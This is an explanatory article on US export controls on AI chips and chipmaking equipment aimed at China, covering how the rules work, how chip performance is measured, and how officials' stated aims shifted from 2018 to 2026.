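# The goals and timing of export controls meant to limit foreign frontier AI

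## What the export controls restrict and how chips become AI capability

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted foreign sales, especially to China, of the most powerful computer chips and the machines that make them. An export control is a rule that forbids sending listed goods, software or technology abroad without a government licence. Governments have long used such rules for weapons and for civilian goods with military uses. The chip controls are meant to limit the artificial intelligence (AI) that other countries can build. AI models need enormous amounts of computing power, or compute, and a handful of companies supply the specialised chips that provide it.

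Supporters of the controls disagree about the goal. Some want to weaken China's ability to build advanced AI over the long run. Others want to limit what Chinese companies can build this year, keep them dependent on American products, or buy time for AI safety research. Evaluating the policy therefore requires asking what the controls are for and whether they take effect at a speed that suits that purpose.

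The answer to the second depends partly on the time to effect, which is the delay between imposing a control and its effect on the models a country can build or run. It also depends on when AI becomes transformative, meaning able to change economies and the balance of power between states on a very large scale. Estimates of when AI will reach a given level of capability, called AI timelines, differ by decades. A control that takes eight years to work would do little for someone who expects transformative AI in three. Someone who expects it in twenty may think even a control that works immediately is a mistake if it leaves China self-sufficient in ten years.

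### How a control works in law

The Bureau of Industry and Security, an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes the American chip controls, issues licences and fines companies that break the rules. It acts under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Whether an exporter needs a licence depends on what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it. For AI chips, exporters also need a licence to supply a company whose ultimate parent is headquartered in China, even if the company itself operates elsewhere, as the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) reminded them in May 2026.

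How hard a licence is to get depends on the review policy. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) set a presumption of approval for most of the destinations it covered. For Macau and a group of countries under American arms embargo, including China, it set a presumption of denial, under which officials refuse applications unless there is a special reason to grant them. *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* (2022), from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes this licence requirement as a ban in practice. The Bureau can therefore open or close a market without changing the list of controlled goods. In January 2026, for example, its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved one class of chips for China from presumption of denial to case-by-case review. Sellers must meet conditions such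 as having an American laboratory test samples and limiting shipments of a product to China and Macau to half of what American customers receive.

The Bureau can also write to an individual company to tell it that certain sales need a licence. It keeps the Entity List, which names organisations that exporters need a licence to supply with controlled items. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *News and Updates* (2026), applications to supply a listed organisation generally face a presumption of denial. According to the same page, Applied Materials, a Californian maker of chipmaking equipment, agreed in February 2026 to pay a penalty of $252 million, the legal maximum, for shipping about $126 million of machines through its Korean subsidiary to a listed company in China.

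A listed organisation can get around the controls by buying through others. In 2015 the United States stopped Intel from selling its best processors to a Chinese military supercomputing centre. CSIS recounts that the centre bought them through shell companies and went on building world-leading machines. This weakness is largely why the October 2022 rules covered a whole country instead of named organisations. In September 2025 the Bureau extended the list to any firm at least half owned by listed organisations. *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year* (Swanson, 2025) explains that the Bureau suspended this extension within two months, after trade talks with China. *Three Chinese Chipmakers Lose Their Special U.S. Export Privileges* (PolicyRisk, 2026) notes a further suspension in November 2026.

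Most advanced chips are made in Asia, so American export controls would achieve little if they covered only goods leaving the United States. Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* (2025) lists four ways an item can fall under the rules: it originates in the United States, it is shipped from there, it contains more than a minimal share of American content, or it is the direct product of American technology or production equipment. Under the last of these, the foreign direct product rule, a chip that a Taiwanese company makes in Taiwan and that never enters the United States still needs an American licence if the factory used American machines or design software and the chip or its buyer falls under the controls.

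*Biden's Unprecedented Semiconductor Bet* (Sheehan, 2022) describes how the United States applied this rule to Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company. Entity listing alone had failed because Huawei could still buy advanced chips from factories in Taiwan and South Korea. The rule closed that route because nearly every stage of chip production uses American inputs. The rule also covers ordinary goods. Bosch, the German engineering company, agreed in June 2026 to pay $36 million for supplying Huawei with sensors and car software produced outside the United States. In December 2024 the Bureau extended its jurisdiction to any foreign chipmaking machine that contains even one American chip. It presumes that all foreign chipmaking machines do, according to Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory*.

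This power lasts only as long as foreign producers need American parts. Sheehan points to satellites, where the American share of world exports fell from 73 to 25 per cent in the decade after the United States tightened its controls.

### What the controls can reach

Finished chips are the most visible target of the controls. Nvidia, in California, designs most of the chips that train and run AI models, and in 2022 it had an estimated 95 per cent of AI chip sales in China. Its software platform, CUDA, helps it keep that position, because customers who leave Nvidia must solve again many programming problems that CUDA already solves. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures Nvidia's chips on production processes tailored to their designs. Stacks of high-bandwidth memory sit beside the processor and come from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. The Bureau added this memory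 to the controls in December 2024. Chinese companies that want to design rival chips need specialised software, and the three leading suppliers (Cadence, Synopsys and Mentor Graphics, which belongs to Siemens) all have their headquarters in the United States.

Export controls also restrict the equipment used to make chips. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns on silicon. In 2018, Washington persuaded the Dutch government not to license their sale to Chinese factories. American firms such as Applied Materials dominate several other kinds of equipment. Sheehan judges controls on chipmaking equipment unusually durable because the tools take years or decades to develop and a few firms in allied countries make them all. The United States therefore needs its allies' cooperation to maintain these controls.

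The October 2022 rules also restricted components for chipmaking equipment, such as precision lasers and mirrors, which often come from a single firm, so that China could not easily build the machines it could no longer buy. In addition, they required "US persons" (citizens, permanent residents, anyone living in the United States and American companies) to get a licence before helping advanced chip production in China. This requirement had an immediate effect because many chipmaking machines need maintenance every couple of days, and the foreign engineers who serviced them had to stop.

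Remote access, which means using chips in another country's data centre over a network, is harder to place in this scheme because no goods cross a border. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes the Bureau's earlier advice that selling computing capacity fell outside the regulations, since the provider ships nothing to the user. Chinese companies could therefore rent chips abroad that they were not allowed to buy. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) connects this to the sudden rise of Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand among the world's leading importers of AI chips. A November 2026 rule now requires licences for hardware bound for data centres that sell Chinese companies more than a set amount of compute. The rule's legal basis is uncertain because the Bureau had earlier backed a bill to give it this authority, and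 Congress has not passed that bill.

The newest controls target the models themselves. Anyone with enough chips can run a model once they have its weights, the numbers set during training. In January 2025 the Bureau announced a control on the weights of closed models trained with 10<sup>26</sup> operations or more. It never enforced that control, and the November 2026 rule removed it, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Before that rule, on June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic, the American AI developer, a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could have access to its Fable and Mythos models. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026). National Law Review's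 *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports that Fable returned on July 1, while Mythos remained limited to approved American institutions. China has also drafted restrictions on exports of its largest models, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026).

Controls on model weights do not prevent distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one. The developer needs only the answers that the stronger model gives to paying users, so a control on access, like the June letter, can limit distillation.

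### Measuring a chip

To separate an AI chip from the processor in a games console, the rules use a measure called total processing performance, or TPP. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, give the formula:

TPP = 2 × MAC_TOPS × *b*

MAC stands for multiply-accumulate, the step of multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a running total. Nearly all of a neural network's computation consists of these steps. MAC_TOPS is the chip's peak rate, in trillions of these steps per second, and the 2 is there because each step counts as two operations. The last term, *b*, is the number of bits in each number. Chips run faster on shorter, less precise numbers, and multiplying by *b* stops that speed from inflating the score.

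Take the H100, which Nvidia released in 2022. The fastest version has an advertised peak of 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations per second, but that figure relies on sparsity, a feature that skips zeros in the data and, by NVIDIA's account, doubles the standard rate. TPP counts only the standard rate, about 989 trillion operations, or 494.7 trillion multiply-accumulate steps. So:

TPP = 2 × 494.7 × 16 ≈ 15,830

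With 8-bit numbers, the speed doubles and *b* halves, so the result is the same. The general control applies to chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, and to chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 if they deliver enough performance per square millimetre. The H100's TPP is more than three times the first threshold and almost ten times the second.

TPP does not measure memory. The later H200 has the same processor as the H100, and so the same TPP. But the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, points out that the H200 runs trained models better because it has six stacks of newer memory, while the H100 has five older ones. The January 2026 rule therefore set a limit on memory bandwidth (6,500 gigabytes per second) as well as on TPP (21,000).

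### From compute to capability

In its 2023 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security justified the controls by arguing that developers use advanced chips to train advanced AI models, that such models can improve weapons of mass destruction, other advanced weapons and surveillance, and that China wants these models so that it can surpass the American military. Chip controls act on the first step in this argument, but developers also use chips to increase AI capability in ways other than training.

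Training is the easiest to quantify. It takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word). A model that uses one trillion parameters at every step and learns from 17 trillion tokens therefore needs about 10<sup>26</sup> operations. About 32,000 H100s running at 40 per cent of their peak speed, a plausible rate for a large run, would take three months to do this.

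The computing demand of large AI models grows faster than chips improve. Del Sozzo and colleagues cite estimates that this demand doubles every 6 to 10 months, and they find that the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's data-centre chips doubles every 1.43 years. Demand therefore multiplies by 2.3 to 4 each year and speed by about 1.6, so developers need 1.4 to 2.5 times as many chips each year as the year before. A country cut off from new chip models could in principle compensate by using more of the older ones, but the number of extra chips it needed would grow every year.

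Before a large training run, developers carry out many smaller ones to test designs, data and training methods. Outsiders tend to overlook these experiments because they don't result in a product, but they use a great deal of compute. The Chinese company DeepSeek is the usual example of a developer succeeding with less compute. It reportedly trained a leading model on a few thousand H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market with slower links between chips, and used clever engineering to compensate. This is real evidence that skill can replace some compute, but weaker evidence that compute matters little, because DeepSeek's published cost for the model left out the earlier research and experiments.

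Running the finished model also requires computation, about two operations per parameter for each token it produces. For a model with a trillion parameters, a 500-token answer takes about 10<sup>15</sup> operations. Chatbots in 2022 answered straight away, but since late 2024 leading models have reasoned through hard problems at length before answering, and they do better the longer they reason. An answer with 50,000 tokens of reasoning takes 10<sup>17</sup> operations, and a billion such answers take as many as the whole training run above. Agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own, use even more.

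Training a model now also involves running it. In reinforcement learning, now a standard stage of training, a model attempts a problem many times and the developer reinforces whatever led to success. Generating these attempts uses much of the compute. Experiments have also become more important because each new method of this kind needs its own trials, and when agents can write and launch experiments, chips become scarcer than labor. The October 2022 rules date from before these changes and restricted only chips that combined high speed with very fast links to other chips, the combination that matters most for large training runs.

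The usual measure of the controls' success is the capability gap, the number of months after the leading models that a country's best models reach the same measured level. Models among the most capable in existence at a given date are called frontier models. Suppose better methods cut the compute needed for a given level to a third each year. A country with a third of its rival's compute would then reach that level one year later, and a country with a ninth would reach it two years later. Even large differences in hardware would therefore cause only modest delays. But the capability gap describes only a country's best model, and a country with a ninth of the compute could still run only about a ninth as many copies.

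## How the declared aims changed between 2018 and 2026

Between 2018 and 2026, American officials gave several reasons for restricting technology sales to China. Some concerned what Chinese companies and the Chinese military could build or run with hardware they could buy at the time. Others concerned what China might be able to do later, above all whether it would learn to make advanced chips itself. Since 2025, officials have added commercial and diplomatic aims, which sometimes require selling chips that the earlier aims required withholding.

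### Staying a couple of generations ahead

For years the United States accepted that Chinese chip technology would improve and tried only to keep it behind. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, called this approach a "sliding scale" in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022), under which the country needed to stay only a couple of generations ahead. As American chips improved, the United States could let China buy better ones while keeping the gap about the same.

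The first Trump administration's measures against Chinese technology companies began with narrower aims. In April 2018 the Commerce Department banned American companies from supplying ZTE, a Chinese maker of phones and network equipment, after finding that ZTE had lied about disciplining staff involved in illegal sales to Iran and North Korea. The declared aim was to punish past conduct. ZTE relied on American chips and came close to bankruptcy. That summer President Trump, who had discussed the case with President Xi Jinping, let the company resume business in return for a $1 billion fine and new management. The case showed how much damage a cutoff could do and that a president might lift one as part of a deal.

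According to WIRED's *Inside the Biden Administration's Gamble to Freeze China's AI Future*, officials justified putting Huawei on the Entity List in 2019 by alleging that it had violated sanctions on Iran, while experts believed they also wanted to weaken the company because its 5G networks might help Chinese spies. When the Commerce Department applied the foreign direct product rule to Huawei in 2020, Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross gave a different reason, the company's "efforts to obtain advanced semiconductors". This restricted one company's present capability and had little to do with AI. Kevin Wolf, an export control official under President Obama, told WIRED that many of the items it covered were not sensitive at all.

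In December 2020 the Bureau of Industry and Security also listed SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, and set a presumption of denial for equipment it would need to make chips at 10 nanometres or below. (Chipmakers name each generation of their technology after a length in nanometres, and lower numbers are more advanced.) SMIC could not yet mass-produce such chips, so the restriction was aimed at its future production.

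### From dependence to denial

Several people who later shaped the Biden administration's policy had worked at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University. One of them, Saif Khan, co-wrote an April 2020 paper recommending controls on chipmaking equipment so that China would remain "reliant on democracies for state-of-the-art chips". Under this plan, American companies would keep selling chips to China but withhold the machines needed to make them. China would have no equivalent of Nvidia, and Washington could cut off the supply of chips later if it needed to.

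WIRED reports that by 2021 some officials no longer thought dependence was enough, because Chinese developers could buy the best American chips and train powerful models with them. Some were concerned about artificial general intelligence, usually taken to mean a system that surpasses humans at all intellectual tasks. Others worried about automated hacking, propaganda or biological weapons, and some were less concerned with AI than with reports that a Chinese supercomputer was helping to develop hypersonic missiles. Some also believed that a powerful AI system could help build even more capable ones, which would widen the leader's advantage, so what China could buy at that point mattered a great deal to them.

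This account rests on interviews with more than ten former officials and policy experts, conducted well after ChatGPT had made AI a central political concern. Some of them may remember having more foresight than they did, but earlier evidence supports part of the account. In August 2020 Ben Buchanan, another of the Georgetown researchers who went on to the White House, warned in print that the United States was running out of time to restrict China's access to compute.

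Banning chips as well as the machines that make them created a lasting tension in the policy. Chinese companies that cannot buy American chips stop depending on them and become customers for whatever Chinese factories can make. The officials knew this, and had heard from experts that China might eventually build its own chip industry and that other countries might design American parts out of their products, but they judged the restrictions worth the risk.

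### The turn of autumn 2022

The first chip restrictions of this kind came in letters to individual companies. On September 1, 2022, the public learned that the U.S. government had told Nvidia and AMD to stop selling their high-end AI chips to China. According to CSIS, several weeks of confusion and criticism followed before the government published the full rules in October.

In his speech on September 16, Sullivan said the old sliding scale no longer suited the strategic environment. For foundational technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips (logic chips do the calculations), he said the United States "must maintain as large of a lead as possible". Under the older practice, officials could allow the sale of a chip once it was old enough. The new aim has no such cutoff, so officials have a reason to refuse every sale that would help China catch up.

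Sullivan spoke of technologies that would matter "over the coming decade", so he was looking well beyond the next few models. He also cited the controls that the United States and its allies had imposed on Russia earlier that year, which he said had forced Russia to use dishwasher chips in military equipment. He argued that such controls could "even over time degrade" an adversary's battlefield capabilities, which is similar to the later argument that chip controls should wear down China's capability year by year. His plan for the lead also included the CHIPS Act, which he promoted in the same speech and which put $52 billion into American chip manufacturing and research.

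Three weeks later the Bureau of Industry and Security published its rules and justified them on narrower grounds. Its press release, *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), said China was using advanced chips and supercomputers to develop weapons, improve military decisions and commit human rights abuses. In the rule itself, the Bureau wrote that the chip controls addressed "immediate concerns" about what China had shown it was willing and able to do, and it described most of the harmful uses in the present tense. In the part on chipmaking equipment, the Bureau looked further ahead and argued that it would be contrary to American interests for China to be able to produce such chips "indigenously".

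The Bureau of Industry and Security treated the equipment and chip controls as urgent, and skipped the public consultation that usually comes before such controls. The equipment controls, which had the longer-term aim, took effect first, on October 7, the day the Bureau announced them. The chip controls took effect two weeks later. The Bureau explained a year later that a six-month delay would have given Chinese factories time to buy the machines they needed.

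In ChinaTalk's *New Chip Export Controls Explained*, Wolf found nothing in the rule to suggest a purely economic motive, but he thought the argument differed from that of earlier controls. Officials had traditionally linked each restricted item closely to a particular weapon. Now they argued that a country needs advanced computing "over time" to modernise its military. Almost any use of a powerful chip can fit this description. The Bureau added that China's policy of military-civil fusion, which removes barriers between civilian and defence research, made it hard to tell who would end up using a chip. Controls with a military aim therefore applied to the whole country, including its hospitals and universities.

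Alan Estevez, who headed the Bureau as under secretary of commerce, took questions about the rules on October 27 at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. He said the government was no longer trying to stay two generations ahead: "We're now just trying to keep ahead" (transcript, CNAS, *A Conversation with Under Secretary of Commerce Alan F. Estevez*, 2022). This sounds more modest than Sullivan's formula, but Estevez also expected the limit on chips to stay where it was as technology advanced. He called the limit a "floor" when Paul Scharre of CNAS asked whether it would rise.

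Under a fixed limit, the gap between the best chips and those China may buy keeps growing, unlike under a sliding one. Suppose that China may buy chips as fast as the best ones available in the year of the rule, and that the best chips double in speed every 1.43 years, the rate Del Sozzo and colleagues found for Nvidia. The best chips would be about 7 times as fast as those China may buy after four years, and about 48 times as fast after eight. With a sliding limit that always lets China buy four-year-old designs, the ratio would stay at about 7. Estevez's floor would therefore produce a growing lead, as Sullivan wanted, but only as long as China could not make better chips at home, which is also why the chip controls needed the equipment controls.

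Estevez insisted that the aim was national security and that the government wanted neither the "economic destruction of China" nor a separation of the two economies. An audience member from the Carnegie Endowment, another think tank, suggested that the rule might harm China's economy more than its military. Estevez replied that economic effects could be a consideration but that national security would outweigh them. He added that the rule covered only the most advanced part of the chip business.

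He was less clear about what China could do to have the controls lifted. He first said that his review of policy towards China would end when China changed its behaviour. Later he listed things it would have to stop doing, such as threatening its neighbours and stealing intellectual property, but added that changing its behaviour was not his job. He also described export controls as part of deterrence, and said he would expect more of them if something started in the Taiwan Strait. Deterrence requires a government to hold some controls back, and bargaining requires it to be willing to lift some, so neither fits easily with the aim of keeping as large a lead as possible at all times.

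### Frontier models and Chinese factories

When the Bureau of Industry and Security revised the rules in October 2023, it gave AI a much more prominent place in its reasoning. A year earlier, it had presented AI as one of several uses of supercomputers, alongside nuclear weapons design and missile simulation. In 2023 it singled out "advanced or frontier AI capabilities", including large foundation models, which developers can adapt to many tasks. It named missile guidance, operational planning and cyberattacks among their military uses.

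The aim still concerned present capability. The Bureau of Industry and Security had learned that some chips just outside its 2022 limits, including Nvidia's H800, were almost as good for training AI models as those it had restricted. It therefore changed how it measured chips. It also extended the licence requirement to more countries, because Chinese companies were buying chips through foreign subsidiaries. In its announcement, *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023), Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said the controls kept a "clear focus on military applications" and promised to minimise unintended effects on trade.

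Estevez explained this revision more plainly at a CSIS event in January 2025, transcribed as *Reflecting on the Commerce Department’s Role in Protecting Critical Technology* (2025). He said the Bureau had set the wrong limit in 2022, when hardly anyone on his team had ever made a chip, and corrected it after talking to chip companies and AI developers. He also recalled that the first rule came out before ChatGPT, which persuaded many people that the technology was real.

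With the package of December 2, 2024, the declared aims shifted mainly to limiting China's future capabilities. The Bureau of Industry and Security said in *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China’s Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024) that the purpose was to "further impair" China's ability to produce advanced chips for weapons and AI. Raimondo, quoted by MeriTalk, spoke of impairing China's ability to "indigenize" production. National Law Review's *BIS Unveils New Semiconductor Rules Against China* (2024) lists two objectives, to slow China's development of advanced AI and to restrict the growth of a Chinese chip industry.

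Estevez told CSIS that the Bureau introduced the package because Chinese factories, unable to buy the best lithography machines, were making advanced chips on older ones by printing a single layer in several passes. Many of the chips were faulty. A company that had to make a profit might have given up, but state subsidies allowed the factories to continue. The Bureau put about 120 Chinese toolmakers on the Entity List to deny them the parts they needed to copy foreign machines. The package also included new controls on high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need immediately, so it had some effect on present capability too.

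### The Diffusion Rule

By the end of 2024, the Biden administration wanted to control where AI chips went worldwide. Axios' *Biden ratchets up AI chip war with China* (2024) reported in December that officials were considering global limits on sales, with a focus on Southeast Asia and the Gulf. At the time, the best Chinese chips were about five years behind the best in the world.

The Bureau announced the AI Diffusion Rule on January 13, 2025, a week before Biden left office. The rule divided countries into three groups. Eighteen close allies and partners could buy chips almost freely. China and other countries under arms embargo remained cut off. About 120 other countries, including NATO members such as Poland and Portugal, faced limits on the total compute they could import. Orders of up to about 1,700 advanced chips did not count towards the limits, and larger buyers could get more by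 meeting security requirements or through agreements between governments.

GZERO Media's *Biden has one week left* describes the rule as mainly a way to maintain American dominance in AI while cutting off adversaries. Sullivan openly stated the first aim in a remark quoted in The Week's *Will Biden's AI rules keep the genie in the bottle?* He said the United States was the leading power in AI and added, "And we intend to keep it that way." Estevez gave more specific reasons the day after the rule came out. He worried that adversaries might steal model weights from poorly protected data centres abroad, or use models there remotely.

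He also described the time horizon more precisely than officials had before. He told CSIS that the "next generations of models", rather than those already in use, would help with cyber warfare and biological development. The controls were supposed to impede models that would threaten the United States "in the near term". That suggests perhaps a few years, which is longer than the "immediate concerns" of 2022 and much shorter than the time China would need to build a complete chip industry.

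The limits on the middle group drew the most criticism. The journalist Chris Stokel-Walker, also quoted in The Week, thought banning exports to China made sense but found restrictions on 120 other countries much harder to justify. Some of those countries hosted data centres that rented chips to Chinese companies, so limiting exports to them served the same purpose as the ban on China. It is harder to see how this applied to Portugal, where the rule makes more sense as a way to keep the largest AI data centres in the United States and a few allied countries.

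### Disagreements inside the Biden administration

The administration never agreed on how much to restrict. Estevez told WIRED that the White House wanted to cover more products, while the Commerce Department, which is also responsible for economic growth, preferred a more tailored list. He said he "argued all the time" with Tarun Chhabra, who led much of the work at the White House, although both wanted to move in the same direction. They could agree on the direction without sharing a view of AI. Estevez thought military planners would always prefer a technologically weaker opponent, whether or not AI was about to reach a turning point.

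Raimondo seemed to question the policy's direction. Towards the end of Biden's term, she told The Wall Street Journal that "trying to hold China back is a fool's errand" and called export controls mere "speed bumps". Weeks earlier, she had presented the December package as the culmination of an effort to impair Chinese chipmaking.

At the CSIS event, someone asked Estevez whether his boss, Raimondo, considered his work foolish. He compared his job to running down an alley and throwing garbage cans behind him, and said people had taken her remark out of context. As he understood it, she meant that spending on American chip manufacturing was critical to national security, and he said nobody argued harder than she did for giving his Bureau more money. In his opening remarks, he had also acknowledged the limits of the controls, saying that China would go on developing models and that the controls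 were a hurdle but "not going to be a dead stop".

Raimondo and Estevez largely agreed about what the controls could achieve, and both promised less than Sullivan had in his speech. If the controls only slow foreign developers down, their value depends on what happens during the delay. To someone who expects transformative AI within a year or two, a delay of that length could be decisive, but it would do little to preserve a large lead for decades.

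Congress mostly pushed for stronger controls. According to The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025), both parties welcomed the controls, Republicans wanted to go further than Biden, and hard-liners had more influence than their opponents for most of the period after 2022.

### The second Trump administration

The new administration kept most of Biden's controls on China but dropped the attempt to ration chips worldwide. In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying with the Diffusion Rule, the Bureau announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to repeal it. Officials argued that the rule would burden American companies and had offended dozens of countries by placing them in a lower class. The same day, the Bureau warned that anyone using Huawei's Ascend AI chips might be breaking American law. Together, these announcements suggest that the administration wanted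 the rest of the world to use American chips rather than Chinese ones.

Policy on sales to China changed direction more than once. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it now needed a licence to sell China the H20, a chip the company had designed to stay within the 2023 limits. Nvidia told investors that officials had cited the risk of the chips going into a Chinese supercomputer. Like the Biden rules, the requirement aimed to deny China present capability, and several former Biden officials told WIRED that they would have done the same with more time.

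In July the administration reversed the decision. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had lobbied Trump in person. According to Phenomenal World (2025), a magazine of political economy, Huang argued that it was better for America if China depended on American-designed chips than if it had none. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said publicly that he wanted to keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology by selling them Nvidia's fourth-best chip. He also linked the sales to an agreement for China to supply rare-earth magnets, which American manufacturers badly needed. In August Trump made the sales conditional on Nvidia paying the government 15 per cent of the revenue. He called the H20 "obsolete" but said it "still has a market", so "we negotiated a little deal".

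Security experts and former officials, some from Trump's first administration, called the reversal "a strategic misstep" in a letter to Lutnick. Buchanan called it "a unilateral surrender".

Trump went further on December 8, 2025, when he announced that Nvidia could sell the much more powerful H200 to approved customers in China and that the government would receive 25 per cent. He promised that this would create jobs and preserve the American lead in AI, and he excluded Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Rubin chips. The Bureau's rule of January 2026 put the decision into effect and also limits how many of the chips can go to China. The government collects its 25 per cent as an import tariff when the chips, which come from Taiwan, pass through the United States for testing on their way to China. This avoids a direct tax on exports, which the Constitution forbids.

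The administration was pursuing at least four aims in these decisions that do not fit together well: revenue, market share, denial and bargaining. The charge raises revenue but makes American chips more expensive, which makes it harder to win market share from Huawei. The cap on shipments reduces both revenue and market share. It makes sense only as a form of denial, as does the exclusion of Blackwell and Rubin. To bargain, the government has to be ready to tighten or relax a control according to what China offers, and a Chinese company that expects this has good reason to look for a domestic supplier even while it can still buy from Nvidia.

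Revenue and trade concessions come immediately, but keeping Chinese developers on American technology is a long-term goal. In pursuing it, Huang and Lutnick returned to something like Khan's 2020 plan, in which China would remain a customer for chips it could not make.

The H200 decision also brought back a version of the sliding scale, although Estevez had expected the limit to stay fixed. The January 2026 rule set its limit for case-by-case review at more than four times the general TPP threshold of 2023, while the best American chips stayed out of reach. Estevez, who was by then at the law firm Covington & Burling, argues in the firm's *China Stands to Close Gap in Tech Race with Relaxed US Controls* (2026) that access to compute remains one of China's key constraints and that the sales will therefore help it narrow the gap in AI. He was defending his own policy, but many supporters of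 the sales also accepted his premise about compute, since they thought Chinese companies would want the chips.

In November 2026 the administration moved towards denial again with its rule on remote access, closing one route to American technology. In the same month, as part of a diplomatic truce, it kept another route open by renewing the suspension of the rule on firms owned by listed organisations.

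The table lists the main steps. "Present" means what China could buy or use at the time, and "future" means what it might later be able to make or develop.

| Date | Measure | Stated aim | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2018 | Ban on supplying ZTE | Punish false statements about sanctions violations | Past conduct |
| 2019–2020 | Controls on Huawei | Punish sanctions violations, then deny advanced chips | Past conduct, then present |
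| October 2022 | Chip controls | Limit weapons development, military AI and surveillance | Present |
| October 2022 | Equipment controls | Keep China from making advanced chips itself | Future |
| October 2023 | Revised chip limits | Restrict training of frontier models with military uses | Present |
| December 2024 | Equipment, memory and Entity List controls | Slow advanced AI and impair Chinese chipmaking | Mainly future |
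| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule | Keep the American lead and protect models abroad | Next few years |
| April 2025 | H20 licence requirement | Keep the chips out of Chinese supercomputers | Present |
| May 2025 | Diffusion Rule not enforced | Relieve American companies and repair foreign relations | Present |
| July–August 2025 | H20 sales allowed, with a 15% charge | Keep China using American chips, obtain magnets, raise revenue | Present and future |
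| December 2025–January 2026 | H200 sales allowed, with a 25% charge and a volume cap | Create jobs, raise revenue and keep the lead in AI | Mainly present |
| November 2026 | Licences for data centres serving Chinese companies | Limit remote access to advanced chips | Present |

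## The view that controls should wear down China's future capability

Export controls meant to wear down China's capability over time do not need to stop anything this year. They can succeed even if Chinese companies keep their current chips, train good models on them and build better chips, as long as the best American chips improve faster. The gap then grows every year, and although engineers can work around it at first, it may become too large for them to overcome.

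Gregory Allen, who led AI research at CSIS, read the October 2022 rules as an attempt to wear down China's future capability. He pointed out to The Wire China in late 2023 that he had titled his analysis "Choking Off China's Access to the Future of AI", and had not written about crushing China immediately. The rules held chip sales at roughly the early 2020 state of the art. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* likewise describes the controls on China as "engineered to degrade its AI capabilities over time", which echoes Sullivan's speech. This goal only requires slowing Chinese efforts, and CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* argues that controls can at best slow and disrupt them.

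### How the gap compounds

Suppose that the best chips become faster by a factor *r* each year, while the best chips China can obtain stay the same. If both start level, then after *n* years:

Ratio of speeds = *r*<sup>*n*</sup>

Del Sozzo and colleagues found a doubling time for Nvidia's data-centre chips that makes *r* about 1.62. At that rate, the best American chip would be 1.6 times as fast as the best Chinese one after one year, 4.3 times after three and 11.3 times after five. When they counted only the fastest chip of each year, they found annual growth of 68.7 per cent, which gives a ratio of almost 14 after five years.

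A complete freeze is unrealistic because Chinese designers and factories improve too. If the chips available to China improve by a factor *d* each year, the ratio becomes (*r*/*d*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The table uses *r* = 1.62.

| Yearly improvement in China's chips | Ratio after 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6 | 4.3 | 11.3 |
| 20 per cent | 1.4 | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| 40 per cent | 1.2 | 1.6 | 2.1 |

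The gap grows as long as China's chips improve more slowly than the best chips, but even moderate Chinese progress removes most of the controls' effect. If China's chips improved by 40 per cent a year, they would be about half as fast as the best after five years of controls.

Rising demand for compute adds to the handicap. McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations in December 2025, estimates that the compute for a frontier training run has grown 4.2-fold a year since 2018. At that rate, an American developer whose chips improve at Nvidia's average pace needs about 2.6 times as many chips each year. A developer whose chips don't improve needs 4.2 times as many. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* says that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, took about 25,000 chips to train. If both developers started from that number, after five years the first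 would need about 2.9 million chips and the second about 33 million. Growth may well slow before then, since few companies could pay for such a run, but after five years the second developer would still need 11 times as many chips as the first.

The difference in cost would be smaller because Nvidia charges more for its newer chips. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that speed per dollar grew by only 40.8 per cent a year, so new chips would offer about 5.5 times as much speed per dollar as five-year-old ones. For the fastest chip of each year, speed per watt grew by 55.4 per cent a year, so a country with five-year-old designs would also need about nine times the power for the same work. China can supply that power more easily than most countries could, and McGuire counts electricity generation among the areas where China equals or surpasses the United States.

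This arithmetic mattered in 2022 because officials believed in scaling laws, the observed pattern that models become more capable as developers train them with more compute. Chris Miller, a historian of the chip industry, gives this account in AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025). He says the American campaign against Chinese chipmaking began in 2018 with the aim of keeping China behind in technology generally. By October 2022, officials had been following AI research closely and had concluded that, if the scaling laws held, nobody could develop and deploy advanced AI at scale without the best chips. His account fits the design of the first chip rule, though some officials also had other motives.

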